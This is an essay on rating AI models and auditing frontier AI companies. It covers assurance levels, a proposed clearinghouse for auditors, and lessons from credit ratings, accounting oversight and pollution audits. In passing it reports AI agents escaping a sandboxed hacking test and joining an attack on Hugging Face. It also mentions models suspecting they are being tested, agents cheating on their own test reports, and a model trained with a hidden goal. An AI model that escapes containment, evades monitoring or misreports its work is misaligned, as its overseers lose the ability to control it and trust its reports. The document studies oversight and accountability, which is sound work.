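Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely used index of general ability the week it was released in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days later. Gray Swan can rerun its tests on a new model fairly quickly, but Stanford's 2025 index took a year to produce, and its information on Anthropic was about Claude 4.

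Company grades should last longer than model grades because an organisation changes more slowly than its models, but they can also miss important events. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and praised its range of tests and use of outside testers. A month after that cutoff, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests. OpenAI did run many tests, so the grade was not exactly wrong, but the institute could not have learned from public documents how poorly OpenAI was monitoring them. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

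Updates to a scorecard can also stop. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, last updated it in September 2025. A buyer whose purchasing rule relied on it would now be judging companies on work from more than a year ago.

### What a government could do with a rating

Government buyers can rely on a bad result more than on a good one. Failing a fair test that competitors pass is clear evidence of a weakness, whereas a pass may reflect leaked questions, a model that suspected it was being tested, or too few runs. FAR.AI applies this reasoning in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a frontier model should withstand using only defences that other developers already have. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement, but warns that passing does not certify a model as secure. Such a requirement would exclude the weakest products.

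The buyer should set a separate minimum for each risk that matters, instead of ranking companies by total score. In the earlier example, a department that needs at least 50 for security would reject lab A however the scores were weighted. The relevant minimums depend on the job. An agent that reads letters from the public needs to resist prompt injection above all, because anyone can write to it. An agent that writes software and reports on its own tests needs a low rate of cheating.

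Company grades are more useful for a long contract, since the supplier will probably replace the model several times before the contract ends. If a company scores low for transparency or governance, officials can ask questions such as what data it trained the model on and who can stop a release. They can then require answers in the contract, which publishers of scorecards can't do.

Before using a model, the department should test the exact version it is buying, with its own instructions and filters, on questions that it keeps secret, as NIST does on its new evaluation platform. It would also need to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. Even then, it needs someone who can find and correct mistakes, because an agent that passes 300 test runs without a mistake could still make nearly 100 a day if it handles 10,000 cases a day.

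Writing any one public score into law would be risky, because labs would train their models to do well on that test and would have more reason to lobby, sue or buy the rater. Kolter hopes Gray Swan's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. That could happen while the tests still measure safety, and governments could help by changing the tests they use and paying raters who do no business with the labs.

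None of these scorecards would help much in deciding whether to stop a model before release. Gray Swan, FAR.AI and the others mostly rate models that people can already use, and the groups that grade companies read documents that labs chose to publish. An official judging an unreleased model, or deciding whether a lab has hidden a failed test, needs evidence from inside the company and a way to know how thoroughly an auditor has checked it.

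## A proposal to grade audits by how far they can be trusted

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. The levels would distinguish, for example, between an auditor who found nothing wrong at a lab after sending questions to a model for three weeks and one who reported the same after reading the company's records for a year.

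Miles Brundage, the lead author, worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026. He argues that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) put it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as a nonprofit think tank that is trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

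### The four levels

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | What the audit can catch | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model from the outside, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Runs private tests, briefly attacks the safeguards, interviews key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Yes, and pilots had taken place |
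| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents | Repeats some of the lab's tests, attacks the safeguards thoroughly, interviews staff across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, rules that staff ignore | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to every model, training data, internal messages about safety | Follows training runs and releases as they happen, accounts for computing power | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
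| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and data centres at short notice | Uses several independent teams, inspects the chips, rewards whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | No, possibly late 2027 |

The lower two levels are meant to catch mistakes. An AAL-1 auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is hiding anything. From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor also checks for deliberate deception.

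The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face illustrate how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have heard that OpenAI ran its hacking tests in a sandbox, and investigated no further. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked for incident records and found the alert of 27 June, if they had sampled the right team. An AAL-3 auditor would have had a good chance of seeing staff advise one another to let the test continue.

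Brundage and colleagues call METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report one of the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. If AAL-3 cost $4 million a year, auditing six labs would cost $24 million a year, which is more than twice CAISI's regular budget but a small expense for the labs.

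AAL-3 is hard mainly because the auditor has to show that nothing important is missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a single safety feature. It is easier to set an upper limit on how much secret training could have happened, because training uses a lot of computing power. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and an auditor can account for 98% of their use over 90 days. The auditor doesn't know what the other 2% was used for, but it comes to 180,000 chip-days, so the lab can't have trained a secret model on more than the equivalent of 2,000 chips running throughout.

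That limit holds only if the lab has not falsified its logs. AAL-4 therefore requires chips that produce verifiable records of their own activity, and cryptographic proofs, which let a lab prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The tools are far from ready. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that hides an evaluator's tests from the lab and the lab's model from the evaluator, but only on small systems that no customer used.

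### A confident audit can find a lab unsafe

A level measures how far an audit can be trusted, not how safe the lab is, so an auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with high confidence that a lab's safeguards are terrible.

The level of assurance matters when comparing labs. As an invented example, suppose one lab in five has a serious flaw, a limited audit finds 30% of such flaws, and a high-assurance audit finds 90%. The chance that a lab has a serious flaw then falls from 20% to about 15% after a clean limited audit, and to about 2% after a clean high-assurance audit. A lab whose AAL-3 report lists two minor faults may well be a safer choice than a lab with a spotless AAL-1 report.

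Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have the chance to fix problems before an audit is published, so the published results will probably look better than the auditors' first findings. These fixes are good for safety, but they hide how often a lab needs an outsider to find its mistakes. Auditors could publish the number of serious problems the company fixed during the audit, without describing them.

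### Why a sound finding about one model can mislead

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. They describe four ways this can happen.

The auditor may have looked at the wrong model. Labs keep many versions, including research models, early versions for partners and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An audit of OpenAI's public models could have missed the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

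After the audit, the lab may change the model's instructions, filters or tools. Any of these changes can affect the model's behaviour without changing its weights. For example, an auditor who had approved Fable 5's strict biology filters at launch would know little about the filters on later versions.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help when other software splits the request into harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's internal service for downloading software seemed safe until thousands of agents could leave messages in it. Conversely, good controls can make a dangerous model fairly safe to use.

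Finally, a lab that protects its product well may still protect its secrets badly. An auditor might find that customers can't get past the model's filters, even though a thief could steal the weights and run the model without them. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

In April, Brundage again argued for auditing organisations in an interview for Lawfare's podcast (Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, has a narrower idea of outside checks. It describes assessments of frontier models, "where appropriate", to confirm a lab's claims, add independent methods or supply expertise the lab lacks.

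### The case for rating the model

Models are worth rating separately from the companies that make them, because a department choosing between Claude and Gemini can't learn from a report on each company's governance which model resists prompt injection better. Company audits are also harder to compare than model tests, because each lab negotiates its own terms.

Another reason comes from Brundage and colleagues themselves, who note that improving a frontier model improves every product built on it, and that nobody can fully trust an audit of such a product without an audit of the underlying model. A hospital supplier that builds on GPT-6.2 Astra needs to know about Astra, and a description of OpenAI's board would be of little help.

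Model ratings also work for open models, which Brundage and colleagues mostly leave out. Once Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3, anyone can remove the safeguards, and better governance at Moonshot can't recall the weights. A government worried about that release can judge little besides the model's abilities.

The money saved depends on the kind of rating. At the paper's prices, AAL-1 audits of 20 new models a year would cost $6 million to $12 million, while AAL-2 audits of six companies would start at about $6 million. Rating models is clearly cheaper only if the rater builds a test once and reuses it. For example, UK AISI's runs on Zero Energy were cheap, but the range took months to build.

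Model ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos about two months after 5.1. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so labs may often replace a model before the auditor has finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should state which version and settings it covers, and lapse when either changes significantly. Findings about how a lab handles warnings should stay valid longer.

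Model ratings therefore suit a purchase, while company audits suit a decision about whether to believe a lab's safety claims before a release.

### Private auditors under public rules

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do the auditing, while governments set minimum standards, approve the auditors and punish negligent ones. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors can pay more and grow faster. In their view, splitting the work also prevents any one institution from having too much power over AI and makes politically motivated investigations less likely. They cite polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to direct government testing.

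The argument about hiring fits CAISI better than UK AISI, which more than tripled its technical staff in two years. The argument about power is stronger. The June export controls on Anthropic followed no settled rule about test results, so evidence from outside the government has some value. But an official who can cancel an auditor's licence can also pressure the auditor. The White House removed a director of CAISI after four days, and a public supervisor of auditors would need better protection from removal than that director had.

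In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the researcher Keller Scholl draws a more basic objection from the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and if an agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Government approval of the agencies didn't help, because an agency lost business immediately for being strict but faced consequences for being lenient only years later.

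Scholl was criticising a related plan for licensed verifiers, but the objection applies here too, particularly to penalties. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000, less than the estimated price of one AAL-2 audit. Governments also hesitate to destroy a large auditor when few others could take over its work, and there are even fewer AI auditors than big accounting firms.

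Brundage and colleagues know this history and recommend standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and less reliance on any one client. In other fields, a typical threshold for concern is 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees coming from one client. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the White House accord, and by no one else, would get almost 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may need a higher threshold. They wanted progress on replacing payment by the company under audit by the end of 2026. But they don't choose an alternative, and until someone does, the comparison with credit ratings is hard to dismiss.

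CDT warns that a poorly designed auditing system could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues share part of this concern and oppose giving labs broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits.

### Insurance and procurement

Labs could still refuse to take part. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will give labs a reason to agree before any law does.

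An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it should want accurate audits. Some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage because they can't price it. Insurers had similar trouble pricing cyberattacks until standard security assessments gave them something to compare. An insurer could charge a lab less after a good audit, or offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard along these lines, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

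Suppose a business buys $100 million of cover, and its insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. The expected payout is $2 million a year. If an audit persuades the insurer that the chance is 1%, the insurer can cut the premium by about $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit. But if the model could cause $100 billion of damage, the insurer would still pay no more than $100 million. The premium would reflect only a thousandth of the possible harm, so it would give the business little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

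Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is better suited to ordinary failures of AI in use than to the deep uncertainty of developing frontier models. They ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

Procurement is simpler because it needs no power over the whole industry. A government could refuse to buy a model for health care or defence unless an approved auditor had examined it at a stated level, and a lab that wanted the contract would have to cooperate. This would have no effect on a company that doesn't sell to governments. Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not prioritise selling to outsiders at all. Demanding AAL-2 before enough auditors can do it would also encourage rushed work, so a government should probably begin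 with AAL-1 and announce a date for AAL-2.

### Rules for independence

The organisations that might do this work have begun to write their own rules. Eight of them, including AVERI, METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it had 12 members by late November 2026. The Forum wrote the AEF-1 standard, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted early.

More than 100 people, including Brundage, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. It asks labs to choose several evaluators with different expertise and no other significant business with the lab. It also asks labs to let evaluators publish after a limited redaction process and speak directly to the board, to protect them from retaliation, and to give them the same access as senior staff who assess the same risks. A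 lab that threatened to sue over an unwelcome finding would break these terms even if it had given the evaluator access to every file.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough to set such rules. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The field is small enough that one person, Rajiv Dattani, co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, co-wrote the AVERI paper and, according to Bak-Coleman, sits on METR's board.

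Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that AEF-1 asks whether evaluators work for the lab or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or hope to join. One person on METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to that question. METR did disclose the talks. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

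AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose any shares held in them by a competitor of the company they evaluate, but it doesn't clearly forbid such a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Anthropic may have sold its stake.

The gap over jobs should be easy to close with one more question. The shared funders are a harder problem, because excluding everyone with ties to the labs would leave very few experts. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent lab employees could do narrow technical work for an audit but not lead it. Official rules may follow. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts in June how independent and qualified outside evaluators should have to be. AVERI now has a director of standards, Patricia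 Paskov, who explained to NPR in September how outside tests can inform a lab's decision to release a model.

### METR and OpenAI's assessors on the scale

The placements below are the present author's reading of the published terms. They are not ratings by AVERI or by the evaluators.

| Criterion | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | AAL-2 if it lasts; it began in October | AAL-1 for Transluce (six weeks), AAL-2 for Apollo (four months) |
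| Access to models | AAL-2; most internal systems, but not the models' architecture | AAL-2 for Apollo, within its topic |
| Access to records and staff | AAL-2; METR can talk to staff freely | AAL-1; mostly selected records and approved staff |
| Methods | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 in the work published so far | AAL-2 in Apollo's plans, with no reports yet |
| Breadth | AAL-2 in principle | AAL-1; nobody checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules |
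| Independence | Mixed; METR takes no payment, but Anthropic chose it | Mixed; OpenAI chose all four and supplies computing power to two |

An audit is probably only as trustworthy as its weakest part, so the part graded lowest should count most. On that basis, METR has most of the access it needs for an AAL-2 audit of Anthropic but has not yet published one. Its autumn investigation lasted 11 weeks, long enough for AAL-2, but examined only how much AI was speeding up research. To reach AAL-2, METR would also need to repeat a sample of Anthropic's safety tests and confirm that the models it examined are the ones customers use.

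The work at OpenAI is closer to AAL-1 overall, although Apollo may learn more about its subject than a typical AAL-2 auditor. Apollo's rule on staff interviews falls on the boundary between the two levels. A staff statement counts as the direct evidence that AAL-2 requires if Apollo can confirm it in the logs, but not if it rests on OpenAI's attestation.

METR could not reach AAL-3 just by spending more time at Anthropic. That level requires the authority to examine any system, process or decision. Anthropic could grant this authority in a contract but has not. AAL-3 also requires an outside body that receives METR's unredacted reports and can inspect METR's own work, and Anthropic can't credibly provide that body itself.

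## A proposal for a clearinghouse that assigns and pays auditors

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that could inspect the work of auditors such as METR in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a Federation of American Scientists memo of 28 September 2026. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, pay them from a pool of voluntary fees from labs, and decide which auditor examines which lab. The government would directly oversee the audit firms.

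### One audit from request to publication

Garcia and Siegel Singh point out that the makers of cars, toys, aircraft and drugs can't simply certify their own products. They favor relying on private auditors partly because they expect two Supreme Court rulings to make neutral technical oversight by agencies much harder. *Loper Bright* (2024) stopped courts from automatically accepting agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* strengthened the president's control over agencies that Congress had meant to be independent. A Lawfare article similarly suggests giving some control to private bodies while a federal agency keeps the final check.

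One audit might go as follows. The accreditation, the fee pool, the neutral assignment and the government oversight come from the proposal, and the other details are illustrative.

A lab that has joined the scheme and paid its fee might want to show that it monitors all its tests of dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI was not doing in July. The lab sends this claim to the clearinghouse, and the two agree on the audit's scope and AI Assurance Level. The clearinghouse rules out any accredited auditors that lack the right skills or have ties to the lab, then picks one of the rest at random. It pays that auditor a fixed $1 million, whatever the auditor finds.

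The auditor spends several months comparing the lab's list of tests with its computing records and monitoring logs, and finds 40 test runs that nobody monitored. The lab can correct factual errors in the draft report and ask the auditor to remove confidential details. The clearinghouse settles any disagreement about the cuts and publishes the edited report. The government overseer gets the full version. A second auditor then repeats part of the work to check the first auditor's findings.

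The lab can't respond by hiring a friendlier auditor next year, because the clearinghouse will choose again. It can leave the scheme, though.

### How lenient auditors win business

Labs now usually choose their own evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan warns that evaluators' contracts with the companies they examine can create a conflict of interest.

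Lenient auditors can win most of a market in which clients choose their auditors, even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose half the auditors are strict and give 20% of their clients a bad report each year, while the other half are lenient and give 5% a bad report. Clients that get a bad report pick a new auditor at random, and the others stay. The strict auditors lose clients four times as fast, so the lenient ones end up with 80% of the market. In general, if strict auditors give a bad report to a fraction a of their clients and lenient ones to a fraction b, the strict ones end up with b/(a + b) of the market. They do even worse if clients deliberately look for leniency. If a clearinghouse assigned clients at random, each group would keep half.

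A strict auditor's favorable reports mean more, but it can compete on reputation only if readers can tell which auditors are strict. They may not be able to tell until a disaster happens, which could take years.

Careful audits also cost more. A commercial auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the White House accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect those who do the work properly from cheaper competitors who don't.

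### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until about 1970, they sold their ratings to investors. They then started charging the issuers (the companies and banks that were borrowing), partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

This arrangement was riskier for mortgage securities than for ordinary company bonds. A bank pooled thousands of home loans and divided the income into slices, with losses hitting the lowest slices first. The top slices could get the best rating, AAA, even if many of the loans were poor. Banks could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only the one whose rating they used. A few large banks arranged much of this business, so an agency that was too strict with one of them could lose a lot of work.

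The agencies also made mistakes that had little to do with who paid them. Their models underestimated how many borrowers would default at once if house prices fell across the country. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

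*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies suggesting that payment did affect credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

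Government rules made the errors more damaging. From the 1930s, American regulators used ratings to decide which bonds banks could hold. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of approved agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed as a cushion against losses. An AAA rating let investors hold a security with less capital or buy one that the rules would otherwise forbid, so they had reason to want the rating even if they doubted it. When the agencies downgraded thousands of securities, the same rules pushed many investors to sell at once, which lowered prices further.

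Issuers still choose and pay most rating agencies, despite the reforms. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to charge banks up front, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank hired a competitor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, limited the other services rating agencies could sell to their clients, and gave the SEC more power to examine them.

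Congress nearly changed that in 2010. In May, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken under which a public board would have assigned a rating agency to each new mortgage security and similar product. In the final law, Congress told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never created the board. Franken's plan would have worked much like the proposed AI clearinghouse, and it failed even though the worst financial crisis in decades had just given Congress a reason to adopt it.

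A mistake in an AI audit could do similar damage if procurement rules, insurance premiums and legal protections all depended on the same result.

### Enron and the audit board

Financial auditing shows what happens when a government supervises auditors but lets their clients keep choosing and paying them. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting. Andersen's clients left after the scandal, and the firm fell apart.

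In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). According to PCAOB's *In the Arena*, a congressional report had recommended a similar body about 25 years earlier, after the railway company Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970.

The PCAOB is a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC. It decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a mandatory levy, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Since 2002, a committee of the company's independent directors has chosen the auditor, which gives some protection against managers who want an easy audit.

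Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress refused and, according to Brookings' *Keeping Corporate Managements Honest*, later made clear to the PCAOB that it still opposed the idea. Brookings suggests a milder rule under which companies would invite bids from other auditors every 15 years. This would help medium-sized firms compete with the few large firms that can audit a global company.

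*Financial Assurance*, by NTIA, the Commerce Department's technology policy agency, judges the system relatively effective and mentions similar boards as a possible model for AI. But in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB tends to pick riskier audits for review, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, a rate that high two decades after Enron suggests that supervision alone does not make auditors careful.

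Supervisors also have to keep their inspection plans secret. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from people who had left the board for KPMG and from people still at the board who hoped to do the same. KPMG's staff used the lists to improve their paperwork before the inspectors arrived, and the firm paid a $50 million fine in 2019. A clearinghouse for AI auditors would face the same risk, because it would recruit from the same small group of people that labs and auditors want to hire.

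The board is a private body, but it still faces political pressure. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the measure did not pass the Senate. The SEC's chairman also had the head of the board replaced that year. The acting head, George Botic, argued in CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) that investors would be worse off without the board. The board was still revising its rules on auditors' quality control in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*.

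### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran the best available test of what happens when someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, certain factories there have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. The auditor visits three times a year and takes samples.

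The system's formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But the plants hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This suggests that some auditors were not taking all the samples.

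The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 plants chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The other 240 plants stayed in the old system. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

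Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare both systems with independent measurements.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor | The plant | The researchers, from a central pool |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
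| Particle readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit in the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but re-checks showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

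Firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the change, because it rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings count for less. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

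The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant's pollution was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and better audits changed plants' behaviour mainly where a bad result had consequences.

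Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced most of the parts together. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

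### What carries over to AI

The flat fee is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to apply to AI, where it would be no harder to use. A clearinghouse could pay every auditor enough to do the work properly, including the cost of running the model, whatever the auditor concludes, with no change in the amount based on the findings.

Random assignment is harder in AI because the market is small. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and the AI Evaluator Forum has 12 members, many of them specialists. A clearinghouse that needed a biology expert with no ties to the lab might find only one or two candidates. The lab could then guess which auditor it would get, and the auditor would expect to be assigned to the same lab again.

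An auditor also needs far longer to learn how a lab works than to sample a factory's waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for more than a year may be better in complex fields. A single three-year term, with no renewal, would let an auditor learn the lab's systems without having to please the lab to keep the work.

A deeper problem is that AI audits have no agreed truth to check results against. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chemical at the same outlet ten days later. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether a model is safe, and a re-check could not show which was right.

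A clearinghouse that takes the choice of auditor away from the lab reduces what an auditor can gain by pleasing the lab, which is especially useful when re-checks are weak. Suppose an auditor gains G from a false report that pleases its client. Someone re-checks the report with probability p, the re-check exposes it with probability q, and the auditor then loses L. Lying is unprofitable on average if p × q × L is greater than G. If G is $2 million and p is 20%, L must be more than about $11 million to deter a dishonest auditor when re-checks expose 90% of false reports. If they expose only 30%, L must be more than about $33 million, which would bankrupt many AI evaluators.

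A second auditor can still re-check some parts of an AI audit fairly well, for example by rerunning a test on a saved copy of the model or checking the logs for alerts the first auditor missed. The clearinghouse could pay a bonus for accuracy on such facts and exclude broader judgements about risk. If it paid auditors for agreeing with a second opinion about overall risk, they would learn to give the conventional answer.

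Another option is to plant a problem and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. Anthropic researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. A clearinghouse could run such exercises before accrediting an auditor. Passing would be good evidence of skill, though an auditor who passes may still miss problems that nobody has imagined.

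The opt-in fee is probably the proposal's weakest part. It stops labs from shopping for a lenient auditor but lets them avoid an audit altogether. Even in Gujarat, where an audit was compulsory and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one, about 30% of plants submitted none in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. If the labs with the most to hide stay out of a voluntary scheme, its published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

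The clearinghouse would also depend on its members for money, so a lab unhappy with its audit could threaten to leave. The pressure that auditors now face would shift to the clearinghouse, which could resist it better because it would have other members and a public role. But it could still start approving auditors whom the labs find easy to work with.

Labs would need a reason to join. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, suggests that labs would opt in to such a system for a trusted mark of approval and more legal certainty. That legal certainty could hurt the public if it meant that people harmed by a model could no longer sue. A government could instead encourage labs to join by buying models only from members, which would not weaken anyone's legal rights.

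Labs may also cooperate less with an auditor they didn't choose. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access partly because the two had worked together for about a year. An unfamiliar auditor sent by the clearinghouse might get only the minimum access the rules required, so the rules would have to specify that access in detail.

### Who else could pay

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that AI evaluation needs a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Several parties besides the lab and an opt-in pool could pay for it.

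Governments could pay auditors from taxes. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) favoured more federal support for independent auditing, after respondents to its consultation warned that companies could capture the auditors they hire. Tax funding would mean auditors no longer relied on the labs for money, but they would depend on yearly budgets and on whoever is in power. Both were problems for CAISI in 2026.

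Philanthropy already pays for much of the field, including METR. It lets evaluators refuse the labs' money, but donors can lose interest, and they often have their own ties to the industry. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by its launch. According to The Decoder, its donors included the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and certification for AI agents, and employees of leading labs. The employees may be trying to make their employers more accountable, but donors who own shares in a lab also gain when the public trusts it.

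Users of the models could pay for audits, as investors once paid for credit ratings. They want accurate results because they suffer if a model fails. But a customer can wait for someone else to buy the report and then read it, a problem that photocopiers caused for the rating agencies. Large buyers, especially governments, could get around this by paying for an audit themselves and publishing it.

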